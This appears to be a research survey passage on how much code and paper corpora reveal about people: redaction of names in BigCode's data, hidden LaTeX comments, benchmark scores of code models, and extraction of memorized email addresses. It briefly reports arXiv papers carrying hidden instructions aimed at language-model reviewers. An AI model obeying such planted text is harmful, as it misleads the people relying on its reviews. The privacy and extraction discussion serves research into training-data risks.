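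## Names, contact details and author traces in repositories and papers

Searching a training corpus takes much less computation than retraining a model without part of that corpus, and the result is the same whether a model trained on it started from Llama 2 or from random weights. Personal information is also the easiest kind of knowledge about people to search for, because email addresses and, to a lesser extent, names have recognisable forms.

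### What annotators found in code

BigCode built its first models from The Stack, its collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. To find out what personal information the collection held, Li and colleagues paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to read 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. The workers marked 22,950 items. About three-quarters were email addresses, names and usernames, and most of the rest were passwords, access keys, ID numbers and IP addresses.

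For names, email addresses and usernames, the workers also recorded the context, such as a licence header or a placeholder. A licence header is the block at the top of a file that lists the code's owner and terms of use. A placeholder is an invented example, such as a fictional customer in a test.

| Item | Licence header | Placeholder | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 | 10,018 |
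| Names | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 | 5,900 |
| Usernames | 503 | 328 | 780 | 1,611 |

More than half of the names were in licence headers, where programmers put them voluntarily to claim credit. A model can learn who wrote which project from these headers, but not much else. The 2,477 names elsewhere may reveal more, since programmers can mention in a comment who broke a function or who has to approve a change.

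These counts don't measure how common personal information is in code. Li and colleagues chose 7,100 of the files because automatic tools had flagged likely keys, email addresses or IP addresses in them, and picked only about 5,000 at random. This inflates the count of email addresses, and probably the count of names too, because licence headers often give both. The workers also missed some items, catching 99% of the email addresses, 89% of the names and 74% of the usernames in 300 files that the team checked.

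Ben Allal and colleagues provide a better measure of prevalence, because they searched every Python, Java and JavaScript file in an earlier version of The Stack. Their tools found at least one email address, IP address or key in 8.1% of the Python files, 6.3% of the Java files and 3.5% of the JavaScript files. They found about 8.5 million items in total across 64 million files. Half of the affected files had only one item, but a few had more than a hundred, including some that seemed to be databases of email addresses. The team had already filtered the JavaScript files, which may explain their lower rate. It didn't search for names in any language.

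Pattern matching for email addresses is less reliable in code than in prose, because code contains many strings that only look like addresses. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten training corpora, estimates that The Stack contains 4.3 million email addresses. In the audit's manual check of 100 matches from The Stack, only 53 were genuine, compared with all 100 from a corpus of scientific papers.

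### How BigCode removed names

Li and colleagues used the annotated files to train a detector, starting from a small model they had already trained on code. They first trained it on 18,000 files that two other models had labelled, then on the files that people had labelled. On held-out files, the detector found 97.38% of the marked names and 98.94% of the marked email addresses. It found only about 75% of the usernames, and only about half of its username labels were correct, so the team left usernames out of the general redaction.

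Before running the detector on the whole corpus, the team added rules to reduce false alarms. One rule ignored detected names without a space, so the program would replace "Priya Raman" but leave "Priya" in the text. The program replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with a marker for each type, and swapped public IP addresses for one of five made-up ones. It treated licence headers like everything else, because the detector couldn't reliably distinguish them from the rest of a file.

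For discussion threads, the team used the detector only for names and pattern matching for email addresses, IP addresses and keys. They also numbered the participants in each thread and removed their usernames from the messages. But if someone wrote "mkessler fixed this last year" and mkessler never posted in the thread, the username stayed.

Usernames may also have entered the data through repository names, which the training text gave before the code one time in five. On GitHub, a repository's full name begins with its owner's username. If the team used full names, StarCoderBase processed millions of usernames next to their owners' work, even though the redaction had removed their real names from the files.

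Lozhkov and colleagues redacted StarCoder2's data differently depending on the source. They removed names, email addresses, keys and passwords from code and discussions, and names, email addresses and keys from documentation and mathematical web pages. They removed only email addresses from arXiv papers, and nothing from Wikipedia. They list usernames among the items they removed from code, but they also say they left StarCoder's redaction method unchanged, and that method skipped usernames. It is safer to assume that many usernames remain.

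Ben Allal and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and keys in SantaCoder's training data, but left the removal of names, usernames and passwords for later work. SantaCoder is therefore better than the larger StarCoderBase for testing whether a model learns who people are from code.

### How many names survive

A detector that finds 97.38% of names misses 26,200 of every million. The true number is probably higher, because Li and colleagues measured this rate against names marked by annotators, who had missed about 11%. If the detector missed all of those too, it would find 86.7% of names (0.89 × 0.9738) and miss about 133,000 per million.

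The rule about spaces adds more. The table shows the effect using an invented figure of one single-word name in five.

| Names left per million | All names are full names | One in five is a single word |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds 97.38% of all full names | 26,200 | 221,000 |
| Detector also misses every name the annotators missed | 133,000 | 307,000 |

Redaction removed most names even at the largest of these figures, but a person's name can still leak if one mention remains, and that becomes more likely the more often the person appears. If each mention independently has a 97.38% chance of removal, the probability that all n mentions are removed is 0.9738ⁿ. That is 97% for someone named once, 77% for someone named 10 times and 7% for someone named 100 times.

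A detector that misses an unfamiliar name once will tend to miss it again, so its misses probably aren't independent. Redaction would then remove every mention of some prolific programmers but hardly protect some people with unusual names. Either way, StarCoderBase's training data probably still names many well-known maintainers. A fair test would use only people whose names the researchers can still find in the redacted text.

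### People in scientific papers

Scientific papers list authors and their employers, acknowledge colleagues and funders, and cite other researchers. *S2ORC* (2019) describes a corpus covering 81.1 million papers, with full text from 8.1 million PDFs and 1.5 million source files. The corpus also contains 380.5 million citation links between its papers. A model could learn from author lists and citations who works with whom and whose results a field relies on.

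Contact details are common too. *What's In My Big Data?* estimates that S2ORC contains 630,000 email addresses, and that peS2o, a version cleaned for training language models, contains 418,000. The audit found no IP addresses in either, but estimates that The Stack contains 4.4 million.

A search for names and addresses reveals little about what else papers contain about people. Acknowledgements can show who helped whom and with what. Medical case reports, which are common in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, follow a single patient. They normally omit the patient's name, but one might describe a 54-year-old farmer who stopped taking a drug because he thought it was making him dizzy. That description connects an action to the belief behind it. No filter for personal information would remove it, yet it is much closer than the farmer's name to the knowledge that matters for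 the safety case.

Preparation can greatly affect which names remain in a dataset. For StarCoder2's arXiv data, Lozhkov and colleagues redacted only email addresses, but they also removed comments, bibliographies and preambles (the set-up code that opens a paper's source file). Some templates put the authors' names and affiliations in the preamble, so many author lists were probably removed too. Acknowledgements stayed, as did names in running text, as in "Kessler proved this for finite groups". The short labels that link a sentence to its reference may also have stayed, and researchers often build these from a surname and a year.

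### What authors leave in comments

Lozhkov and colleagues removed LaTeX comments, which may be the most revealing part of a technical corpus. Most arXiv authors write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a percent sign keeps the rest of a line out of the finished PDF. arXiv also publishes the source files, so anyone can read the comments.

Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with source files. They found 644 million comments, many of them copied from templates. Removing those that appeared in more than two submissions left 114 million, and 75% of submissions contained at least one of these. They used a language model to sort the remaining comments by type. It classed most as old drafts of paragraphs or disabled formatting, and 7.9%, about 9 million, as conversation between coauthors. The classifier makes mistakes, so this last figure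 is rough.

The conversations include criticism of the writing and discussion of how to present results. Reading some of the to-do notes, the team found authors admitting weaknesses that the published paper doesn't mention. Training on such a file exposes a model to both what the authors believed and what they chose to tell their readers. This is hard to dismiss as only a privacy problem, because it shows people managing what a reviewer will think.

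Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, looked for this kind of material in a random sample of 100,000 submissions. They used a language model too, and checked about a tenth of its findings in these categories by hand:

- It flagged personal information in 6,984 papers.
- It flagged material about peer review in 3,386 papers, a category that includes notes on how to respond to reviewers.
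- It flagged disputes between coauthors, or doubts about their own results, in 3,283 papers.

So roughly one paper in 30 has hidden text about reviewers. Pennekamp and colleagues also confirmed nine submissions with commented-out instructions to language models, which their authors may have added to influence automated reviews. A model would be unlikely to learn a strategy from nine submissions out of 2.7 million alone. But an AI safety researcher who chose physics and mathematics papers to keep a system away from human manipulation would probably not expect to find such instructions in them.

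After Dubniczky and colleagues removed boilerplate and frequently repeated comments, their arXiv sample contained just under 275 million tokens of comments. If the rest of arXiv is similar, all arXiv comments total about 8 billion tokens, more than the 6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in StarCoder2's data. But most of this text would be abandoned paragraphs about the papers' subjects, so a model would learn much less about people from it than from Wikipedia.

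Leaks through comments in a paper's source files are among the few that a developer can easily prevent. The cleaning tools available to authors are unreliable because the cleaned source must still produce the same PDF. Pennekamp and colleagues found that the best-known tool, which arXiv recommends, broke or visibly changed 19% of the papers they tried it on. A developer who only wants text for training doesn't need the PDF and can delete anything that might be a comment. Deleting comments from code would do more harm, because they explain the program and probably help a model learn to write it.

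### Recognising authors without their names

Text can still carry traces of its authors after their names are removed. Programmers have habits in how they space their code, name variables and word their comments. People who write papers in LaTeX have habits too, and many define their own macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. Dubniczky and colleagues describe how Pei, Yang and Wu used author-specific macros and commented-out text to infer how people had collaborated on 1.6 million LaTeX submissions. This suggests that such traces are common enough to study in bulk, but it doesn't show how accurately they identify one person among many.

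A few unusual habits could be enough to identify an author. Picking one person out of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits of information, which is about 20 bits for a million people. A habit shared by half of them, such as indenting with tabs, supplies one bit. A macro name that only one author in a thousand uses supplies about ten, so two such macros would be enough if they were independent. They often aren't, because coauthors copy each other's files and students inherit their supervisors' macros. A rare macro may therefore identify a research group better than it identifies a person.

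People also leave traces when they reuse files. Pennekamp and colleagues found that 8.4% of submissions reuse a bibliography from an earlier submission unchanged, which could link two papers by the same people even without an author list. They also looked at 115 submissions that contained an unused style file for conferences run by USENIX, a computing association. Of these, 77% had appeared at venues that don't use that style, so USENIX conferences may have rejected some of them first. This sample was small and not representative.

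This kind of information helps a language model during training, because the model can predict the rest of a file better if it recognises from the first half that the author is a beginner, is in a hurry, or always catches errors in the same way. This is an example of the implicit human models that worry Kumar and Garrabrant, since nobody wrote the file to describe its author. However, the model may represent the style only as a property of the file, without connecting it to a person who has beliefs and plans. Knowing that someone rarely writes comments also helps very little in predicting whether they would notice a deception.

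Researchers could measure whether a code model uses such traces at all. Let x be a file, s another file by the same programmer, and d a file by a different programmer on the same project. With all names removed, the model's gain from knowing the author is

log P(x | s) − log P(x | d).

If the average over many files is clearly above zero, the model is using something about the author that it found in s. The two comparison files should be about equally close to x in subject, or the difference could come from the topic. SantaCoder and PolyCoder would both suit this test. A positive result would show only that the model can pick up an author's habits from the text it is given, not that it remembers the author from training.

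### From the corpus to the model

These audits all establish that information about people was available, but a model may not have learned it. Some of it never reaches the training text. Pennekamp and colleagues found location data in 7,326 submissions and usernames in the hidden file data of 11%. Much of this was attached to images and PDFs, which a developer who keeps only the LaTeX text would discard. Other details reach the model once among hundreds of billions of tokens, and a model with a billion weights is unlikely to retain most of them. The direct way to find out which details a trained model kept is to prompt it and compare its output with the corpus.

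An audit of training text is stronger evidence when it finds no trace of a person than when it finds one. If a thorough search shows that a person's name and usernames appear nowhere in the text, a model trained from scratch on that text can't have learned who they are from it.

BigCode's imperfect redaction could help show what a model learned. It missed some programmers' names in StarCoderBase's training data and completely removed others, although both groups wrote similar code. Researchers could choose people from each group who had appeared equally often before redaction, then ask the model to match them to their projects. If the model did better on the people whose names remained, it almost certainly learned the connection from the training text.

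## How code models trained from scratch score on tests about people and society

Li and colleagues gave StarCoderBase several standard tests of English as well as programming tests. The model was trained from random weights, so any knowledge it contained came from its GitHub training data, about a fifth of which was natural language.

### General knowledge and reading

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to sociology. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues used the version that puts five solved examples before each question.

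CoQA tests reading comprehension by giving the model a passage and a series of connected questions about it, such as who arrived and then where she went. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the model's answers overlap with those in reference answers.

The comparison included CodeGen-Multi, which began as a general model, and three general models, GPT-NeoX and two LLaMA models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained GPT-NeoX on the Pile, and Meta trained the LLaMA models, the predecessors of Llama 2. The fourth column of the table corrects the MMLU score for guessing. The formula, (score − 25)/75, gives the share of questions a model answers correctly without guessing, assuming it picks at random on the rest.

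| Model | Weights | MMLU | MMLU corrected for guessing | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi | 16B | 27.8% | 4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | 32.9% | 11% | 0.73 |
| StarCoder | 15.5B | 33.9% | 12% | 0.67 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5B | 34.2% | 12% | 0.67 |
| LLaMA | 7B | 35.1% | 13% | 0.71 |
| LLaMA | 13B | 46.9% | 29% | 0.73 |

StarCoderBase's MMLU score is low, about what a model would get by knowing one answer in eight and guessing the rest. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the score is too far above chance to be luck. StarCoderBase also beat CodeGen-Multi on both tests, even though CodeGen-Multi was built on a general language model. Inheritance from a general model therefore can't be the only source of such scores in code models, and starting from one doesn't guarantee them.

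CoQA measures reading comprehension rather than prior knowledge, because the answers are in the passage. StarCoderBase got 92% of GPT-NeoX's score. A model trained on GitHub material can apparently follow ordinary English quite well, so the worry that a restricted system would learn from its operators' messages applies to code models too.

### Why StarCoderBase beat CodeGen-Multi

StarCoderBase and CodeGen-Multi are almost the same size, so size can't explain the gap in their scores. StarCoderBase trained on a trillion tokens, about twice as many as CodeGen-Multi, which may have helped. But its separate text sources supplied less natural language than CodeGen-Multi got from the Pile, so its higher scores probably didn't come from training on more English.

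Forgetting better explains why CodeGen-Multi scores 6.4 points below StarCoderBase. CodeGen-Multi's parent, CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile, as GPT-NeoX did. If CodeGen-NL would score the same 32.9% on MMLU as GPT-NeoX, then CodeGen-Multi's later training on code lowered its score by about 5 points, which is most of the gap. GPT-NeoX is somewhat larger, so this may overstate the loss. CodeGen-NL's weights are public, and running MMLU on it would settle the question.

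General models avoid this problem because nobody retrained them on code. StarCoderBase and GPT-NeoX are roughly level, with StarCoderBase 1.3 points ahead on MMLU and 0.06 behind on CoQA. The larger LLaMA model is a closer match for training, since Meta also used about a trillion tokens and it has slightly fewer weights than StarCoderBase. After correction for guessing, its MMLU score was more than twice StarCoderBase's. Restricting the training text to GitHub therefore seems to have kept out a lot of what MMLU tests, though clearly not all.

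Some of the remaining differences may reflect skill at taking tests. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?*, show how large this effect can be. They trained small models from random weights, each on about 200 million tokens of one programming language or one collection of ordinary text. They then gave the models three solved examples, followed by logic problems to answer with "PROVED", "DISPROVED" or "UNKNOWN".

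Nine of the ten models trained on code scored between 29% and 35%, about what guessing would give. Two of the three models trained on ordinary text scored 0%, and the third scored 14%. The code models had learned from the examples that one of three words should come next, but they hadn't solved the problems. A model trained on web pages kept repeating the opening of the prompt. When Uchiyama and colleagues fine-tuned the models on logic problems, the ordinary-text models scored higher than the code models.

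MMLU is less exposed to this, because researchers usually compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model that can't handle the format scores around 25% rather than 0%. CodeGen-Multi's 27.8% could therefore understate its knowledge. But CodeGen-Multi, like StarCoderBase, was trained heavily on code, so any formatting skill that code teaches should have helped both. That skill is more likely to have given StarCoderBase an advantage over GPT-NeoX.

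A model's score also depends on the form its answer has to take. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, StarCoderBase solved 8.4% when it reasoned in English and 21.5% when it wrote a short program to calculate the answer. The larger LLaMA model scored 17.8% in English and 16.9% with programs. A code model may therefore contain more knowledge of people than its English answers show, so researchers should pose some questions as code or data.

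The training data might also have contained the tests, since people keep copies of benchmarks on GitHub. A model that had memorized the answers could score well without having learned much about society. Li and colleagues removed files that matched five programming and mathematics benchmarks, but their list doesn't include MMLU, CoQA or the stereotype tests. Outsiders can check for copies using the team's search index of the training files and a faster tool, also released by the team, that detects matching strings of 50 characters.

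### What an average over 57 subjects hides

The published MMLU score is a single average, so it doesn't show which subjects StarCoderBase did well on. Its entire margin above chance could have come from questions on computing and physics.

StarCoderBase probably beat chance on at least some questions about law, history, psychology or business. About a third of the test's subjects are in science, mathematics and computing. If StarCoderBase had only guessed on the rest, it would have needed about 53% on that third to average 34.2%. That is unlikely, because the larger LLaMA model averaged less than 53% over the whole test and StarCoderBase was weak at mathematics.

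A model can beat chance on psychology questions without knowing psychology, because shortcuts such as choosing the longest option can work here too. Researchers can estimate how much these shortcuts contribute by showing the model the four options without the question. If it still scores above the 25% expected from guessing, the excess doesn't reflect knowledge of the subject.

Both StarCoderBase and the LLaMA models are available to researchers, so breaking the scores down by subject would take little effort. The most interesting subject for the safety case is "moral scenarios", in which the model judges whether ordinary Americans would consider a described action clearly wrong. That comes close to the predictor of human approval that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A score well above chance on it would matter more than a high score in sociology, where the questions mostly test knowledge of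 terms and theories.

### Stereotypes

StereoSet measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. Each item is a sentence with a gap and three possible fillers. For "our housekeeper is", the fillers are "Mexican", which fits a stereotype, "Italian", which goes against it, and "computer", which makes no sense.

The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped filler to the one that goes against the stereotype. A score of 50 means no overall preference. The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful filler to the senseless one. A third measure, ICAT, combines them:

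ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

The ICAT score is 100 for a model that always prefers sense to nonsense and has no overall preference for stereotypes, and 0 for one that always picks the stereotype. StarCoderBase scores 76.65 (86.18 × 44.47/50), CodeGen-Multi scores 67.55, and the larger LLaMA model scores 64.14.

Li and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, in which the model chooses between two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A score of 50 is again neutral.

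| Test | StarCoderBase | CodeGen-Multi | LLaMA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 58.76 | 67.34 | 66.54 |
| StereoSet, profession | 53.24 | 60.67 | 60.95 |
| StereoSet, race | 56.48 | 60.58 | 64.94 |
| StereoSet, religion | 55.69 | 56.16 | 57.95 |
| StereoSet, overall | 55.53 | 61.29 | 63.40 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 50.76 | 54.96 | 59.16 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 74.29 | 54.29 | 76.19 |
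| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 61.94 | 59.08 | 67.84 |

(The CrowS-Pairs column heading in the paper is StarCoder, the version with extra Python, although the text refers to StarCoderBase.)

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs give conflicting results, so it isn't safe to conclude that models trained on GitHub material are less stereotyped than those built on general language models. On StereoSet, StarCoderBase leaned towards stereotypes about half as much as CodeGen-Multi, which scored close to LLaMA. That would fit with CodeGen-Multi having inherited stereotypes from general text and kept them. But on CrowS-Pairs, CodeGen-Multi had the lowest overall stereotype score, and on religion StarCoder scored 20 points above it, nearly level with LLaMA.

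Both tests put StarCoderBase or StarCoder above the neutral point overall, by more than chance would explain. This is decent evidence that stereotypes leaked from the training data, though the tests can't show whether they came from web pages, discussions or sample records in programs. But this kind of leakage matters little to the safety case.

Even a score near 50 would be ambiguous. A model might get it because it learned a stereotype but doesn't favour it, or because it never learned the stereotype. The language modelling score helps distinguish these cases. StarCoderBase scored 86.18 overall on that measure, just below CodeGen-Multi at 87.25 and LLaMA at 87.62. It had clearly learned which words belong in a sentence about a person, although word associations would be enough for that.

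### Offensive text

Toxicity tests measure what a model writes more than what it knows. Li and colleagues took 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that often leads models to write offensive text, and had each model continue them for up to 128 tokens. A classifier flagged 0.42% of StarCoderBase's continuations as toxic, 0.21% of CodeGen-Multi's and 0.74% of LLaMA's. A list of offensive words flagged 1.12%, 0.82% and 1.43% respectively, ranking the models the same way.

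CodeGen-Multi was trained on far more ordinary web text than StarCoderBase, yet it produced offensive output least often. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model's training data contained no offensive language. A code model might continue an insult with a line of code, which the classifier would count as harmless.

### Reasoning tests

Li and colleagues compared StarCoderBase with 15 other models on the reasoning tasks in HELM, a large suite of language tests. StarCoderBase had the fourth-best average rank, ahead of several general models about ten times its size. The table shows some of its scores beside those of GPT-NeoX and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

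| Task | StarCoderBase | GPT-NeoX | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing nested brackets correctly | 85.4 | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Finding patterns in abstract symbols | 44.0 | 20.4 | 50.2 |
| Short stories about people and objects (bAbI) | 50.4 | 46.8 | 65.3 |
| Law school entrance questions | 19.0 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
| Choosing the case that supports a legal argument | 53.2 | 51.5 | 62.2 |

StarCoderBase did best on tests of brackets and symbols, which resemble code. Its scores on the law school questions, which have five options, and the legal cases, which have two, are about what guessing would give. Its high rank is therefore almost no evidence of knowledge about people.

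The same caution applies to SantaCoder, which was trained only on program files. Uchiyama and colleagues mention that it did better than GPT-NeoX on HELM, but they give no scores. If its advantage also came from symbolic tasks, that advantage wouldn't be evidence of leaked knowledge about people.

In their own paper on SantaCoder, Ben Allal and colleagues report one test that involves writing English. SantaCoder had to describe a Python function from its first line, and its descriptions overlapped more with the programmers' descriptions than InCoder's did, though InCoder is a code model six times its size. For a function called dailymotion_download, one version of SantaCoder wrote "Download a video from Dailymotion." Comments alone can evidently teach a model to write a short, sensible sentence. But the function's name supplies most of the content of this one, and writing it requires no knowledge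 of people.

Uchiyama and colleagues found that small models rely heavily on the words programmers choose. Removing comments and unused text from the Python files lowered a model's score on the logic problems from 34% to 23%. When the team also replaced the names in the code with random strings, the score fell to 0%, because the model could no longer follow the examples. These models had only 124 million weights, but the result suggests that a model can learn a useful amount of English from names alone.

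*Seed-Coder* (2025), a report by ByteDance's Seed team, gives a hint of what happens at larger scale. It describes a model with 8.2 billion weights that appears to have been trained from scratch, on 6 trillion tokens. The team left out general web pages and considers the model's general understanding of language limited as a result. That is mildly encouraging for restricted data, but the team's evaluation concentrates on programming, and the team is comparing the model with others such as Qwen3, which trained on 36 trillion tokens.

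Seed-Coder's data was also less restricted than it sounds. For its first trillion tokens, the model was trained on web pages related to code or mathematics. The code-related collection alone came to about 1.2 trillion tokens, more than StarCoderBase's entire training, and it included online shops and discussion forums. The team adjusted its filters by type of website, partly because they had been scoring forums too low. If Seed-Coder turned out to contain a lot of knowledge about people, these pages would be the likely source.

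### Why results from Codex don't count

The best-known claim that code models understand everyday life comes from Madaan and others, who reported in 2022 that Codex was good at commonsense reasoning. According to a summary by Uchiyama and colleagues, OpenAI's code model code-davinci-002 beat the text model text-davinci-002 on commonsense tasks in serialized form. In such a task, the model might write out the steps of baking a cake, and which step depends on which, as a structured list or a program.

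This result about code is interesting, but it isn't evidence of leakage. Chen and colleagues built Codex from GPT-3, whose training data included plenty of text about cakes, and there is no reason to think that Codex's successors were built from models trained on less of it. A general model may have learned the steps but still write them out badly in a rigid format, and training on code would fix that without adding any facts about kitchens. Uchiyama and colleagues connect the finding with their own models, whose advantage lay largely in answering in the right form.

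Tests of whether Codex can track beliefs would have the same flaw. The commonsense tasks are still worth reusing because they suit code models, and StarCoderBase could attempt them without knowledge inherited from a general language model. If it could list the steps of a wedding or a job application about as well as Codex, that would be evidence that a model can learn how people organise their lives from GitHub material.

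### Predicting what people believe

None of StarCoderBase's scores measures whether it can predict someone's false belief, the ability on which most of the safety case depends. The closest tests are CoQA and bAbI. In a typical bAbI story, Mary picks up a ball and walks to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the ball is. To answer, the model has to keep track of where Mary and the ball are, but not what Mary believes.

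The scores suggest that StarCoderBase could take such a test. It can answer questions about a passage, and it gets about half of the bAbI questions right, so a failure wouldn't necessarily mean that it couldn't follow the story.

Li and colleagues also prompted the model with the opening of a GitHub issue in which a user of the transformers software library reports running out of memory. The model continued with a reply from a second user, who explained that the library wasn't at fault and suggested freeing up memory or processing less data at once. The reply looks a little like reasoning about beliefs because it corrects what the first user seems to think, but maintainers write similar replies every day, and a model could produce one by matching the error message to the usual answer.

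A better test would use the same format with details that no stock reply could supply. Suppose a maintainer announces in a thread that a server has moved from port 8080 to port 9090. In one version, a user called Tom thanks her for the announcement. In the other, he thanks her for something else before the announcement and hasn't returned to the thread since. Later Tom writes a script to connect to the server, and the model has to fill in the port. It should favour 9090 more strongly in the first version than in the second. A control question about which port the server now uses would have the same answer in both versions.

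If StarCoderBase passed many such items, with the wording varied enough to rule out shortcuts, that would be much stronger evidence against the STEM AI proposal than its MMLU score.

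## Memorized personal data extracted from code models

In an extraction study, researchers collect a model's outputs and check which of them match its training data word for word. These matches can sometimes show which training text the model's knowledge came from, which a benchmark score rarely does.

In an untargeted study, researchers give the model little or no prompt, let it write thousands of samples, and search the whole training corpus for matches. In a targeted study, they give the model the first part of a passage from the corpus and check whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Targeted studies take less work because the researchers already know the right answer, but the success rate depends heavily on which passages they choose. The prompt also contains real training text, so any name in the prompt came from the researchers, not the model.

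### Why an email address has to be matched

Language models easily invent email addresses. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured this with seven general models, all trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the energy company Enron. In each run, they gave a model 5,000 prompts, searched the replies for strings formatted like email addresses, and compared them with 86,689 addresses from the Enron emails. With one set of prompts, a model with 1.3 billion weights produced an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per run, of which only 27 matched. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 matched.

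The true number of leaked addresses may be higher, because the team checked only for Enron addresses and the Pile contains others. But counting every address-like string would have given 60 times the number the team could confirm. It is easy to overcount in the same way with code, because a model that writes the top of a source file will often put something like an address after the word "author", whether or not it has memorized one.

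A generated email address can also match a real one by chance, since many companies build addresses from first and last names. Suppose a model generates n different addresses at a company that has m real ones, and all V possible name combinations are equally likely. The expected number of chance matches is then n × m / V. With 1,600 generated addresses, 5,000 real ones and a million combinations, we would expect 8 chance matches. Common names would raise this number because they are more frequent both in the model's guesses and among the staff.

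Luck probably explains few of Makhlouf and colleagues' matches. Across all their runs, the models reproduced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. Guessing wouldn't produce a 160-fold difference in rates unless the most repeated addresses were also the easiest to guess.

The number of real addresses reproduced also rose with model size. With prompts that contained no real text, a model with 160 million weights reproduced 6 real addresses per run, and a related model with 1.4 billion weights reproduced 263. A much larger technical model would therefore probably memorize more from the same files than studies of small code models suggest.

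### Code models trained from scratch

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, generated 20,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from CodeParrot, prompting it only with a start-of-text marker. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least six consecutive lines exactly matched lines in the training files, including comments and spacing. More than half of the samples contained such a passage, and the team found 40,125 different ones. Ten million samples yielded over 8 million, so the smaller search had exposed only a small part of what the model had memorized.

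They also scanned the 20,000 samples for personal information, though they didn't count names. After discarding addresses that contained the word "example", they found 914 email addresses that also appeared in the training data, along with 25 IP addresses and 25 keys. That is about one email address for every 22 samples, or for every 44 memorized passages.

This is good evidence that a code model trained from scratch can memorize contact details, though 914 is probably too high. The team matched only the addresses, not the surrounding lines, so a few could match by chance. Others may not belong to anyone. One in seven of the email addresses that BigCode's annotators marked in code was a placeholder, and placeholders don't always contain the word "example".

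The sources disagree about whether CodeParrot's developers trained it from scratch. Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues say they did, but Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, describe it as a pretrained GPT-2 model fine-tuned on programming problems. Al-Kaswan and colleagues may have mistaken a shared architecture for shared weights. But if they are right, researchers would have to search GPT-2's web text for the 914 addresses before attributing them to code.

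Yang and colleagues also generated 20,000 samples from StarCoder. Its training data was too large for the same comparison, so they ranked the samples by a measure that favours less routine memorized text. They then searched GitHub for the top 100 and found matching passages for 75. This is weak evidence of how often StarCoder reproduces its training data, because they searched only for the samples most likely to match.

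One StarCoder sample reproduced a list of cryptocurrency addresses followed by a contact email address. The cryptocurrency addresses matched those on GitHub but the email address didn't, which suggests that the model had trained on a copy in which the email address was redacted but the cryptocurrency addresses were not.

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2, which very likely began from random weights too. They chose 1,000 Java passages, each 300 tokens long, that appeared more than three times in the training data. Given the first 250 tokens, the version with 15 billion weights completed the last 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases.

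The researchers sorted the passages by type by hand. The largest model completed 81% of the passages that were mainly data, such as dictionaries, and 76% of the licence texts, but only 35% of the ordinary code. The high rate for data is a concern because programmers often store lists of contributors or customers this way.

Salerno and colleagues report numerous memorized names, email addresses and GitHub links but don't count them, so the share of memorized samples that contain personal data is unknown. Lozhkov and colleagues had tried to remove names and email addresses from StarCoder2's code before training. The filter therefore probably missed any names or email addresses that the model completed, unless they came from a second set of Java files that Salerno and colleagues used to fine-tune the models.

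The second set also shows that an exact match can be misleading. Its creators had removed files that closely resembled those in BigCode's collection. Yet before any fine-tuning, the three StarCoder2 models could already complete 25% to 30% of the passages that occurred more than three times in the set. They may have memorized the same boilerplate from other files, or predicted it from Java's rigid patterns. For passages that occurred only once, the rate was about 2%. An exact match is therefore much stronger evidence when the passage is rare, but models are least likely to memorize such passages.

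### Code models with a general start

Al-Kaswan and colleagues mainly studied CodeGen, which was trained on the Pile, then on code in six languages, and then on Python. They cut 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 that one CodeGen model could finish from the first 100 tokens. They gave each model only 50 tokens and checked whether its next 50 matched the original exactly. For comparison, they used 1,000 passages from the Pile that other researchers had selected in a similar way with GPT-Neo.

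The table gives the share of passages that the models with 2.7 billion weights completed exactly, in the order of training.

| Passages | CodeGen-NL | CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-Mono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | 7.7% | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| The Pile | 57.5% | 31.0% | 20.2% |

Training on code made the models recite more code and less of the Pile. But even after both stages of code training, CodeGen-Mono completed a fifth of the Pile passages. GPT-2, which hadn't trained on the Pile, completed fewer than 2% of them at every size tested, so the passages weren't just easy to guess. A code model built on a general language model can therefore recite text from its general training. Since the Pile includes the Enron emails, a CodeGen model that writes an office worker's address may have learned it before its code training.

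The largest CodeGen-Mono completed 47.1% of the Python passages. The team had kept only passages that a related model could already finish, so this figure isn't the share of its training data that CodeGen-Mono has memorized. While sorting the passages, the researchers found several names, email addresses and usernames, but they don't report how many.

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) studied privacy leaks from Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They found that many of the leaks were indirect. When asked about one person, the model tended to give information about other people closely related to that person in the training data.

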